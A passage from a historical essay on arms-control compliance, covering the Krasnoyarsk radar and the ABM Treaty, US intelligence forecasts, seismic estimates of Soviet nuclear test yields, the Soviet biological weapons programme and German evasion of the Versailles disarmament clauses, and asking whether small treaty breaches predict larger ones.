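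Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who took part in Cold War arms control, described the choice of site in their book *The Big Five*, which Krepon quotes. The treaty would have allowed a radar on the northern periphery, at a place like Noril'sk, but the weather there would have made construction extremely difficult and there was no infrastructure to support it. Building near Krasnoyarsk was much easier. After long study and debate among officials, Dmitri Ustinov, the minister of defence, and the General Staff swung the decision toward Krasnoyarsk. "The economic rationale proved the determining factor", Savel'yev and Detinov wrote, adding that nobody at the time could have imagined the political trouble that followed.

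An internal note from the time is harder to dismiss than the memoirs of former Soviet arms controllers, whom it suited to blame thrift rather than aggression. On 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Soviet official who dealt with arms control, wrote that the construction "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because the antenna faced the interior of the country when it should have faced outward. He gave its purpose as covering the north-eastern direction of missile attack, which is early warning. He added that the Americans had been given numerous explanations about space tracking and were disputing them. Katayev was admitting a violation to his own side while his government was denying it abroad.

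Even the early-warning benefit was modest. The radar never entered service, and Podvig judges that the resulting gap in coverage was not a serious problem. The only American missiles that could have exploited it were the Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific, which were an unlikely choice for a disarming first strike because they could not reliably destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. He also argues that Soviet planners required their system to detect only a massive attack, not every possible launch.

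Of the rival explanations for a breach, deliberate violation for convenience fits this case. The Soviet government knew the rule, expected the legal difficulty and prepared a false description to get around it. An analyst could reasonably have treated the lie as a bad sign, since a government with an innocent explanation usually has less reason to invent one, but what this lie concealed was an early-warning radar on a cheap site.

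Savel'yev and Detinov's account does not support the theory that Moscow was probing for an American reaction. They describe officials who failed to foresee a strong reaction, whereas a probe would have been designed to provoke one or to show that none was coming. Washington's silence about earlier radars could still have had a weaker influence by making trouble seem unlikely and the cheaper site seem safe.

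### From denial to demolition

The Soviet leadership took almost three years after Katayev's note to concede the point in public. A memorandum of 21 November 1987, in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, shows how senior officials proposed to handle the issue before a summit. Without admitting a violation, they pointed to a new American phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland and another under construction at Fylingdales in Britain. Both were outside US territory, and Washington defended them as modernisations of existing radars. The officials suggested that each side mothball its disputed radars and drop its complaints. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

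The memorandum denied that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a territorial missile defence. Its six signatories included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, who would presumably have known about any such plan. Since the memorandum was also a brief for negotiators, its denials are weaker evidence than Katayev's admission. The proposed bargain is better evidence than the denials, because a government that meant to abandon the treaty soon would have had little reason to bind itself for another decade. Cheating while the United States stayed bound would have been difficult, since hundreds of interceptors and their radars across the country would have been very hard to hide from satellites.

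Officials in Washington came to argue over how serious the breach was in law. In July 1988, Powell told Reagan in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that the president's advisers were split over whether to declare the radar a material breach. A paper for their meeting, published by the State Department, applied the Vienna Convention's test and found a good case that the siting rule was essential to the treaty, given how long large radars take to build. A briefing book for the incoming Bush administration that November, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, called the radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty.

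The Soviets were already softening their position. In August 1988 Viktor Karpov, who ran arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, had a private lunch in Geneva with the American negotiator William Burns. By Burns's account, preserved in another State Department note, Karpov said the Soviets recognised that the radar was in the wrong place and would remove everything except its space-tracking functions. Washington wanted more. Instructions to the US delegation, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, called for demolishing the transmitter and receiver buildings and destroying their foundations with explosives.

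Nitze and Timbie argued that the remedy had to remove both the early-warning capability and the Soviet head start, so that building a forbidden radar there would again take as long as the negotiators had assumed in 1972. Nitze and Timbie were willing to let the power supply and some support buildings stay. Such a remedy reduces the danger whatever the violator intended, so the Americans did not have to settle their argument about Soviet motives.

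Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, gave in when he met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming in September 1989. According to Krepon, he said the radar was for early warning, that his country had built it there for convenience and to save money, and that it would come down. In October, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported, he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty and that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". That explanation was too lenient on the leadership, since Katayev had stated the legal position in a short note in 1986 and Shevardnadze himself had signed the evasive memorandum of 1987. The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

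### What the intelligence estimates predicted

The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (October 1982) is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. It gave a "fairly low, but nevertheless significant chance (about 10 to 30 percent)" that the Soviet Union would abrogate the ABM Treaty and deploy defences beyond its limits in the 1980s, the danger that the radar later seemed to foreshadow.

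The analysts had reasons to worry. Soviet doctrine called for limiting the damage from a nuclear war, which missile defence would help to do. The Soviet Union had active research programmes and was steadily improving its ability to deploy a widespread system. If either side abrogated the treaty, such a system could be in place by the late 1980s or early 1990s. But the treaty also benefited the Soviet Union. It left Moscow with a missile defence when the United States had nothing similar, and Soviet leaders apparently believed it had slowed American research while their own went ahead. Above all, the analysts thought a deployment would provoke the United States and perhaps its allies into a rapid military build-up that could erode the Soviet gains of the previous decade.

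Two agencies disagreed with the main text's estimate. Army intelligence put the chance lower, at 10 per cent or less for the 1980s unless conditions changed substantially, and thought it would be higher in the 1990s. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the main text's estimate might be too low. It stressed Soviet doctrine and the preparations already made, and suspected that Moscow might no longer feel a need for restraint. But it believed that the available intelligence did not allow anyone to quantify these factors with confidence, and it gave no figure.

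The next general estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92*, adopted the judgements of October 1982. The radar was discovered after that estimate. If the agencies had read the radar as a strong sign of an approaching breakout, later estimates should have shown a higher probability of one.

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s*, completed in April 1985, expresses particular concern that continuing development gave the Soviet Union the potential for widespread missile defences. It says the new radars would be technically capable of supporting such a system, but that agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets would rely on them for it. The declassified key judgements, from which censors removed several passages, give no probability of deployment but refer to alternative views on its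 likelihood in another volume.

The press reported a much more alarming version. In *Soviets' plans surpass limits called for in missile treaty*, a *Washington Times* article of that June, Gertz (1985) cited an unnamed administration official who said that, according to the new estimate, the Soviet Union was likely to deploy a nationwide mobile missile defence in 1986. The released key judgements contain no such forecast, and the Soviet Union did not deploy such a defence that year.

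The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (April 1986) re-examined the likelihood of a widespread deployment beginning in the 1980s and judged it unlikely, with roughly "a 10-percent chance", down from the earlier 10 to 30 percent. The agencies thought Soviet leaders would probably decide that the long-term response, particularly a united Western commitment to SDI, outweighed the near-term military benefits. If the Soviet Union did deploy, the agencies thought it would more probably wait until the early or middle 1990s and use a new generation of equipment. The Defense Intelligence Agency again objected that the figure might be too low, and denied that the Soviets would need to wait for a new system.

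By December 1988, the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* (1988) judged deployment beyond the treaty's limits unlikely through at least the mid-1990s, although analysts still believed that the Soviet Union had developed the capability for it. They also saw no convincing evidence that Mikhail Gorbachev had changed the Soviet approach to fighting a nuclear war. The key judgements record no dissent on missile defence.

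### How much of the fall was only the calendar?

The forecasts of 1982 and 1986 covered different lengths of time, so the lower estimate in 1986 does not necessarily show that the agencies became less worried after learning of the radar. The first forecast ran for a little over seven years, from October 1982 to the end of 1989, while the second covered less than four. If an event has not happened by the middle of a period, the chance that it will happen before the end should normally fall, even if the monthly risk has not changed.

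Suppose the agencies began with a 20 per cent risk, the middle of their range, and that it was spread evenly over the period. About 51 per cent of the period remained in late April 1986. The remaining risk would then be

1 − (1 − 0.20)^0.51 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. The published figure was roughly 10. In annual terms, the risk was about 3.0 per cent a year in the first forecast and 2.8 in the second, which is no real change. The shorter window alone could account for the whole fall.

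The result depends on the starting point. An analyst who began at 30 per cent would have had 17 per cent left by April 1986, so a figure of 10 would mean that the intervening evidence had been reassuring. An analyst who began at 10 per cent would have had only 5 left, so the same figure would be an increase. The assumption that the risk was spread evenly is also doubtful, because a nationwide defence would have taken years to prepare and most of the danger probably lay towards the end of the decade. If all of it lay after April 1986, the passing of time would not have reduced the original 20 per cent at all, and a figure of 10 would mean that the agencies had halved their estimate for other reasons.

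If the agencies had treated the radar as a strong warning, with the likelihood ratio of 2.7 used for the invented breach in the discussion of Bayes' rule, the remaining risk of 11 per cent would have risen to about 25 per cent. For them to end at 10 per cent anyway, other evidence would have had to cut the odds by about two thirds. Something like that is possible, since SDI had begun after the first estimate and the 1986 analysts expected it to restrain Moscow. The radar could therefore have modestly increased the agencies' estimate of the risk even though the overall figure did not rise.

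But the passage that gives the new figure does not mention the radar as a reason for concern, and it compares the new odds only with the old range of 10 to 30. If the discovery raised the estimate for a time, the increase had disappeared by April 1986. One reason may be that the agencies had never relied on Soviet good faith. In 1982 they already assumed that Soviet leaders would keep or leave the treaty according to military advantage, so they could infer little from a breach of the siting rule about whether the Soviets would leave.

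The outcome slightly favours the lower estimates. An agency that estimated a 10 per cent chance of deployment gave a 90 per cent chance of no deployment, while one that estimated 30 per cent gave a 70 per cent chance. The ratio is only about 1.3, so one decade without deployment cannot show which agency judged the danger better. The Defense Intelligence Agency's dissent cannot be scored because it contained no number.

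### What followed

The Soviet Union never built a nationwide missile defence. It improved the permitted system around Moscow and campaigned publicly to keep the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972", mainly to oppose SDI. When it signed START in 1991, it declared that START would be viable only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty.

American pressure may have contributed to this outcome. The 1986 analysts thought fear of the Western response held Moscow back, and without protests over Krasnoyarsk, Moscow might have feared that response less. Yet neither Katayev's note nor the account by Savel'yev and Detinov mentions a plan for nationwide defence that American protests could have stopped. The pressure had a clearer effect on the radar itself, which the United States made a condition of further progress on strategic arms.

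Krepon suggests that the Krasnoyarsk radar foreshadowed the cruise missile that Russia deployed decades later in breach of the INF Treaty. He thinks that in both cases the military wanted something a treaty prohibited and the government offered an unconvincing technical explanation. He calls this idea speculative.

The United States eventually left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build its own missile defences. That month, Woolf (2002) reviewed Russia's possible military responses in *National Missile Defense*. The treaty's end also removed the rule against inland early-warning radars. Russia began building a new one at Yeniseysk in the 2010s, and it entered full service in 2017 as part of an effort to close the remaining gaps in Russia's missile-attack warning.

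## Did the wider Soviet record form a pattern of cheating?

The Krasnoyarsk radar was one of many Soviet violations that American officials alleged in the 1980s. Some officials thought the number of alleged violations mattered more than any single one. They grouped together charges of an illegal missile, a poorly announced military exercise and a germ weapons programme, and inferred that Moscow would cheat on whatever it signed next. That inference depends on how many of the charges were true and whether the true ones had a common cause.

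### The charges and the people behind them

In late 1983 the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens who advised the president, finished a study of Soviet conduct since 1958. The committee accused the Soviet Union of 17 "material breaches" of nine treaties and four other international commitments, and also listed ten suspected violations. Seven of the 17 concerned the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s (SALT), according to the Hungarian-American periodical Amerikai Magyar Értesítő (1984).

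Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* described most of the panel's members as hawks and arms control sceptics, and reported that they relied heavily on data from David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst. Sullivan worked briefly at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1981, but lost his job after pressing the administration to endorse what one official called "a laundry list of every Soviet misdeed since the birth of Lenin". He then advised three conservative Republican senators, who engineered the release of the panel's findings in October 1984.

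President Reagan held the study for ten months and distanced himself from it when he released it. He wrote in his covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984) that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the panel's methods or conclusions. A White House official told Time that embracing the study would have been "the kiss of death for arms control", because nobody could explain why the United States was still negotiating if all of it was true.

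Reagan had already sent Congress his own shorter list in January 1984, largely because of pressure from the same senators. That report, also in the Reagan Library (1984), gave a level of confidence for each of seven issues. The administration conceded that the evidence was ambiguous on three of them, and outside experts thought it was inconclusive on all seven. Some of the charges have since held up better than others. The table splits the first charge in two because one half has held up much better than the other.

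| Charge in January 1984 | Stated confidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive biological weapons programme | Violation | Russia acknowledged that it had inherited the programme |
| Toxins and other chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Violation | Further studies in 1986 had no positive results, and many scientists reject the toxin claim |
| Inadequate notice of the Zapad-81 exercise | Violation of a political commitment | By 1987 Washington agreed that Moscow was announcing every exercise that required notice |
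| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | Moscow admitted it in 1989 |
| Encrypted data from missile tests | Violation | The encryption was real, but SALT II banned it only where it impeded verification |
| SS-25 missile, a second "new type" under SALT II | Probable violation | The Soviet Union deployed the missile, and Hafemeister counts it among the clearest violations |
| Deployment of the SS-16 missile | Probable violation | Washington still called it only probable in 1987 |
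| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Washington dropped the word "likely" in 1990 |

### What officials thought would follow

In the declassified pages of the Reagan Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report*, the committee says that Soviet non-compliance had increased markedly since 1972 and that the United States had rarely stopped a violation after verifying it. The only clear success the committee could name was the removal of Soviet offensive weapons from Cuba in 1962.

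But 1972 is an awkward starting point for measuring an increase. The Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, the first SALT agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention that year, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the Helsinki Final Act and SALT II by the end of 1979. A government that broke a constant share of its rules would have committed many more violations after 1972 because it had many more rules to break. The committee would have needed a rate of violation, which doesn't appear in the declassified pages.

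The administration's January 1984 report made the predictive argument cautiously, saying that known violations did harm partly by raising suspicion of undetected ones. By March 1987 the forecast was more specific. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) concluded that a series of Soviet activities related to missile defence together suggested Moscow "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory".

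Only one of those activities, the Krasnoyarsk radar, was a firm violation. According to the report, the Soviet Union had probably tested air defence equipment improperly alongside missile defence equipment. The report called the development of movable components a potential violation and the quick reloading of launchers an ambiguous situation. It said there was insufficient evidence to judge whether newer anti-aircraft missiles could stop ballistic missiles.

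Four weak clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together multiply the odds of a nationwide defence by about five if they were independent. These four probably were not, because a country that was modernising its permitted missile defence around Moscow and running a very large air defence network could have produced all of them without planning a nationwide defence, and none ever appeared.

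Even trivial breaches contributed to the case for a pattern of cheating. Underground Soviet nuclear tests had sometimes leaked radioactive debris across the border, which the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids. The 1987 report acknowledged that the debris posed no calculable health risk and had no apparent military significance. But it said the Soviet refusal to discuss the leaks cast doubt on Moscow's sincerity "on the whole range of arms control agreements".

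In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits, and he gave the continuing pattern of Soviet non-compliance as his main reason. The United States exceeded the limits that November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

### Measuring a nuclear test from another continent

Scientists could eventually check the charge about nuclear testing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified it by the mid-1980s, but both said they had observed it since March 1976. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two sides agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

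An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains how analysts use these waves to estimate the explosion's yield. They measure the first waves to arrive, called P waves, at many stations and average the results into a magnitude. Each extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times larger. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on past explosions of known yield.

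The American formula was derived mostly from explosions in Nevada. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and carries the waves well. The same bomb therefore registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so analysts have to subtract a correction from the Kazakh magnitude before using the formula.

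Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give that formula for large explosions, where Y is the yield in kilotons and m the magnitude:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

By the early 1980s, the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk were registering a magnitude of about 6.2. Without any correction, log₁₀ Y = 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, which gives a yield of about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. Evernden and Marsh report that the US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977, but they estimate that the right value is 0.45.

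| Correction | Adjusted magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20 (US government, 1977) | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

The two corrections differed by a quarter of a unit, but the smaller one made the bomb appear twice as large. It implied that the Soviet Union was flagrantly breaking the treaty rather than testing close to the limit, as the larger correction implied.

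Evernden and Marsh had good reasons for a correction of 0.45. Seismologists can also estimate yields from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and are largely unaffected by the hot rock below. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave estimates were three to four times the Rayleigh-wave estimates, and the correction made the two agree for Semipalatinsk. A separate method, based on how long P waves took to arrive, gave the same figure.

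That still leaves 173 kilotons, which is above the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh accepted that the biggest tests might have somewhat exceeded the limit, but thought that local rock or a small error in the formula could equally explain the excess. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991), the seismologist Lynn Sykes derived a formula for the Soviet site itself, in which magnitude equals 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y. With this formula, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to almost exactly 150 kilotons. Sykes had also recalculated the magnitudes, so the match should be treated as approximate, but it suggests that Soviet designers were working right up to the limit.

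### Three agencies against three

American officials had known about the problem for years. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that in 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock is also cold, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1976 the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Carter administration, which took office the following January, protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the Air Force's own scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. It recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to make sure it never underestimated a Soviet test.

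The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* claimed that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. The Alaskan explosion is hard to reconcile with that claim. The foundation was right that the correction removed apparent violations, but these had been artefacts of Nevada's geology.

A cautious correction makes sense for a military planner who wants to know the worst case, but it is a poor basis for an accusation because it deliberately makes tests near the limit appear to exceed it. Officials then compounded the error by misstating the uncertainty. The Air Force's estimates were supposedly accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability",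 have a yield as high as 300. In fact, van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below.

In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling a violation likely. But poor instruments leave the same doubt whether or not a country is cheating, so the doubt is not evidence either way (in Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is one).

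Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalled that six government agencies split evenly that year over whether the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that they had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. He kept the finding in his report that March, even though the report said that the government was still reviewing its methods for estimating Soviet yields.

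Hafemeister thought the process was politicised. Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the administration opposed, and an accusation of cheating relieved the pressure to respond. Van der Vink and Paine go further and describe a strategy of delay. None of the three was a neutral observer. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed long discussions of monitoring techniques for much the same reason.

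The Office of Technology Assessment suggested looking at all the tests together. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 measured above 150 kilotons, and so did about the same number of American ones. Any country that tests at the limit will get such a result, because about half of its largest explosions will measure slightly above it. It was still suspicious that the biggest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty took effect, but the Office noted that the Soviets might have moved their large tests there from the Arctic.

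In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests on site. American technicians lowered a cable into a hole beside the Soviet bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, a method called CORRTEX. Sykes cites a press report that the American and Soviet teams obtained 115 and 122 kilotons. The two governments had agreed in advance to keep the explosion between 100 and 150, so the measurement could not by itself show that earlier tests were legal. Its value was that it gave seismologists an explosion of known size in Kazakhstan, and the result fitted the formulas that Sykes was already using. (At the matching American test in Nevada, according to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department announced that the test had conformed to the treaty.)

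In February 1990 the Bush administration grudgingly dropped the charge of "likely" violations from its compliance report, which still said that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented to ratification that September without a dissenting vote. For most of a decade, the case for a Soviet pattern had included a charge that the evidence did not support, which weakens that case as a basis for forecasting.

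### Six small violations and 1,846 missiles

The INF Treaty gave American officials much better evidence because it put inspectors on Soviet soil, and they soon found problems. Besides the transport, data and X-ray disputes described earlier, the Soviets had moved training launchers without notice and briefly parked some SS-20 missiles just outside two sites where they were destroying the missiles. The two governments settled the parking problem by redrawing the sites' boundaries.

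The undeclared SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe were a more serious matter. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s under the treaty while its allies held another 72, so nearly a quarter of the known missiles had gone undeclared. A planner worried about breakout would look for leftover missiles like these, but they did not lead to breakout. Moscow had lost control of its allies by the time Washington learned of the missiles, and *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a State Department review of 35 years of compliance reports, records that the early INF problems were all eventually resolved.

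Despite these breaches, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, which could carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States gave up 856 warheads. When the Senate approved the first START treaty in 1992, it asked the executive branch to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The resulting report, of March 1993, dismayed Hafemeister, who had worked on the request. Its section on the INF Treaty spent four pages on violations and a fifth of a page on compliance. The report left out the missile totals, which the Senate committee had already published, and dropped the words "military significance" from its title.

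Hafemeister had a stake in arms control and was defending his own committee's work, but the bias he identified matters for forecasting. Officials describe each violation separately, with its date and the dispute over it, but report destroyed missiles as a total. A reader who learned about the INF Treaty from such reports would badly overestimate how often the Soviet Union violated it.

### The biological weapons programme

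The hardliners were right about the most serious charge, that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, and allows only small quantities for protective and other peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and ratified it in March 1975. The General Advisory Committee concluded that Moscow had expanded its weapons facilities between those dates and had afterwards kept running research, production and storage sites, including those at Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk.

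From the early 1970s the Soviet government built up a second, ostensibly civilian biological weapons network, later known as Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Ford records that Russia has never satisfactorily documented what became of it.

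The same official finding contained one of the weakest charges. Washington accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", for attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The biologist Matthew Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots collected as evidence were pollen-filled bee droppings. By 1987 the administration reported that new studies had produced no positive results, but it saw no reason to amend its conclusion. An analyst who judged the whole finding by the toxin evidence would also have dismissed a real programme.

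### Was the Sverdlovsk outbreak a warning?

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military biological facility in the city, but some scientists, including Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that the spores had spread through the air. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility, and animals had died in villages further along the same line.

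The outbreak was a sign of a violation already under way, rather than a small violation that came before a large one. No article of the convention forbids accidents, and the major defection was several years old when the leak briefly exposed part of a programme that Moscow otherwise kept well hidden.

Even then, the outbreak was weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight. A laboratory making vaccines, which the convention permits, could also leak anthrax. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have caused all the deaths, so the death toll could not show how much the facility was producing. The false story about meat was worrying because a government with a legal laboratory had less reason to lie, but Soviet officials also concealed ordinary industrial accidents. The outbreak was a much stronger reason to demand an inspection than to draw a firm conclusion.

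The convention gave nobody a right to inspect. In 1970, according to the advisory committee, the Soviet ambassador Roshchin had argued that verification was impossible in practice because it would mean "controllers in every laboratory". The treaty that followed also required no regular declarations at first, so a violator had almost no minor rules to break. Analysts who relied on minor violations for warning would have missed the largest Soviet defection of the period. Under the INF Treaty, which had detailed rules and resident inspectors, analysts recorded six violations by a government that was destroying its missiles as promised. Two treaties are too few to establish a rule, but the number of small breaches on record plainly depends on how closely anyone is watching.

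### One government, several kinds of conduct

Soviet cheating did not appear in every kind of agreement, as it should have if it were a general habit. The largest group of charges in the committee's study concerned strategic arms, yet Ford, an official otherwise severe about Moscow's record, names these as the area in which Russia consistently complied after the Cold War, at least up to 2020. (Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.) The biological programme, by contrast, continued under both Brezhnev and Gorbachev, and American reports accused Russia of continuing it as late as 2005.

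Ease of concealment explains some of the difference. Fermenters inside a pharmaceutical plant are easier to hide than hundreds of missile interceptors or a 300-kiloton explosion. An analyst in 1985 who knew about the germ weapons should have trusted Soviet promises less in general. It would have been reasonable to lower expectations of compliance most for other treaties that nobody could verify, and much less for those that satellites and seismometers could monitor.

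Ford suggests another explanation, that Moscow cheated most when relations with Washington were bad and behaved better as they improved. The dates fit, since relations were improving in the late 1980s, when Moscow signed the INF Treaty, gave up the radar and gave fuller answers about Sverdlovsk. But Ford's evidence is the American reports, and relations with Moscow may also have affected how readily Washington made accusations. The test-ban charge faded in 1990 even though the seismic records of the old explosions had not changed. In Ford's account, the next bad period began in the 2000s, when Russia secretly developed the cruise missile that led the United States to leave the INF Treaty.

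## When did early breaches end in open abandonment of a treaty?

The best evidence for treating small breaches as warnings comes from Germany and Russia, whose violations ended in the collapse of treaties. Germany evaded the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles throughout the 1920s and repudiated them in 1935. Russia secretly built a missile that the INF Treaty banned and openly suspended two other treaties that limited its forces.

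### German evasion in the 1920s

The victors of the First World War drafted the Treaty of Versailles without Germany and designed its military clauses to leave the country unable to attack. The army could have no more than 100,000 men, all long-serving volunteers, and no General Staff to plan a war. The treaty also banned tanks, heavy artillery, chemical weapons, submarines and military aircraft, and gave Allied inspectors the right to go anywhere in Germany.

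The German army began evading these clauses at once, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP). It re-created the General Staff under the name Truppenamt (Troops Office) and kept close relations with paramilitary groups full of former soldiers. From 1925, Krupp arms designers worked under a false name on new artillery and a family of tanks, which they called light, medium and heavy tractors. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where German manufacturers also tested their aircraft. German and Soviet soldiers tested tanks together at another base in Kazan. German engineers designed submarines for construction abroad, and Spain, Finland and Turkey let Germans run the sea trials.

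Some of this may have been legal, because the treaty did not explicitly forbid German-owned companies from making weapons in other countries, as Krupp did in Sweden and the Netherlands. Germany also kept some large promises. It destroyed nearly all its tanks, armoured cars and heavy artillery, and its navy observed the main limits on ships until 1929, when it started work on three battleships that would exceed the treaty's weight limit.

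NIPP judges that no single violation in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but that together they laid the foundations for later rearmament. An official who judged each breach separately by its military significance could have dismissed nearly all of them.

### What the inspectors reported

The Allied control commissions were too small to inspect thoroughly. The Allies had also agreed to work through a German liaison committee, whose first head was a Prussian general strongly opposed to the treaty. The committee's officers often blocked or delayed visits, and people at the sites almost always knew of "surprise" inspections in advance. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany refused to accept French and Belgian inspectors, and inspections almost stopped for most of that year.

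In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt the General Staff, was recruiting and training volunteers, held too much equipment, and had failed to reorganise its police or ban trade in war material.

Britain and France had hinted that they would leave the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory. They stayed another year, during which Germany proposed a security treaty for western Europe that became the Locarno Pact of October 1925. The Allies then withdrew in January 1926 with the violations unresolved. That December, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the violations at length in parliament, including the secret work with the Soviet Union, but his speech changed nothing. The Allies disbanded the commissions in January 1927, and the League of Nations took over the task of investigating German compliance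 but did nothing.

The Allies had long known everything Scheidemann told parliament except the Soviet cooperation, so they failed to enforce the treaty mainly because they lacked the will. Earlier threats of occupation had worked. In 1920, for example, Germany quickly met most Allied demands after the Allies threatened to occupy more territory.

But their information also had gaps that would have misled a forecaster. The report of December 1924 mainly described how Germany was keeping its military organisation and manpower. The Allies never discovered the "tractors", and they learned about Lipetsk and Kazan too late to do much about them. This hidden work was at least as useful to the later tank and air forces as anything on the inspectors' list.

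### Did the breaches predict 1935?

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and at first continued the secret work on a much larger scale. Krupp was to deliver 650 tanks in the year to March 1935, and by 1934 the parts for 12 submarines were at the Kiel naval base awaiting assembly. In March 1935 Hitler publicly renounced the military clauses, introduced conscription and announced an army of 500,000 men in 36 divisions, compared with the ten divisions the treaty allowed. A year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, which Versailles had demilitarised.

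The small breaches did come before the large one, but ten years separated the inspectors' report from the repudiation, and a government with different aims took power in between. The democratic governments of the 1920s violated the treaty steadily but never renounced it, and they complied at least partly when the Allies jointly pressed them. NIPP thinks that even a very nationalistic democratic government would probably not have dared to dismiss the treaty as Hitler did. An analyst in 1927 who extrapolated from the known breaches would have predicted more secret work. Predicting the events of 1935 would have required foreseeing Hitler's rise, which the inspectors' findings could not have helped with.

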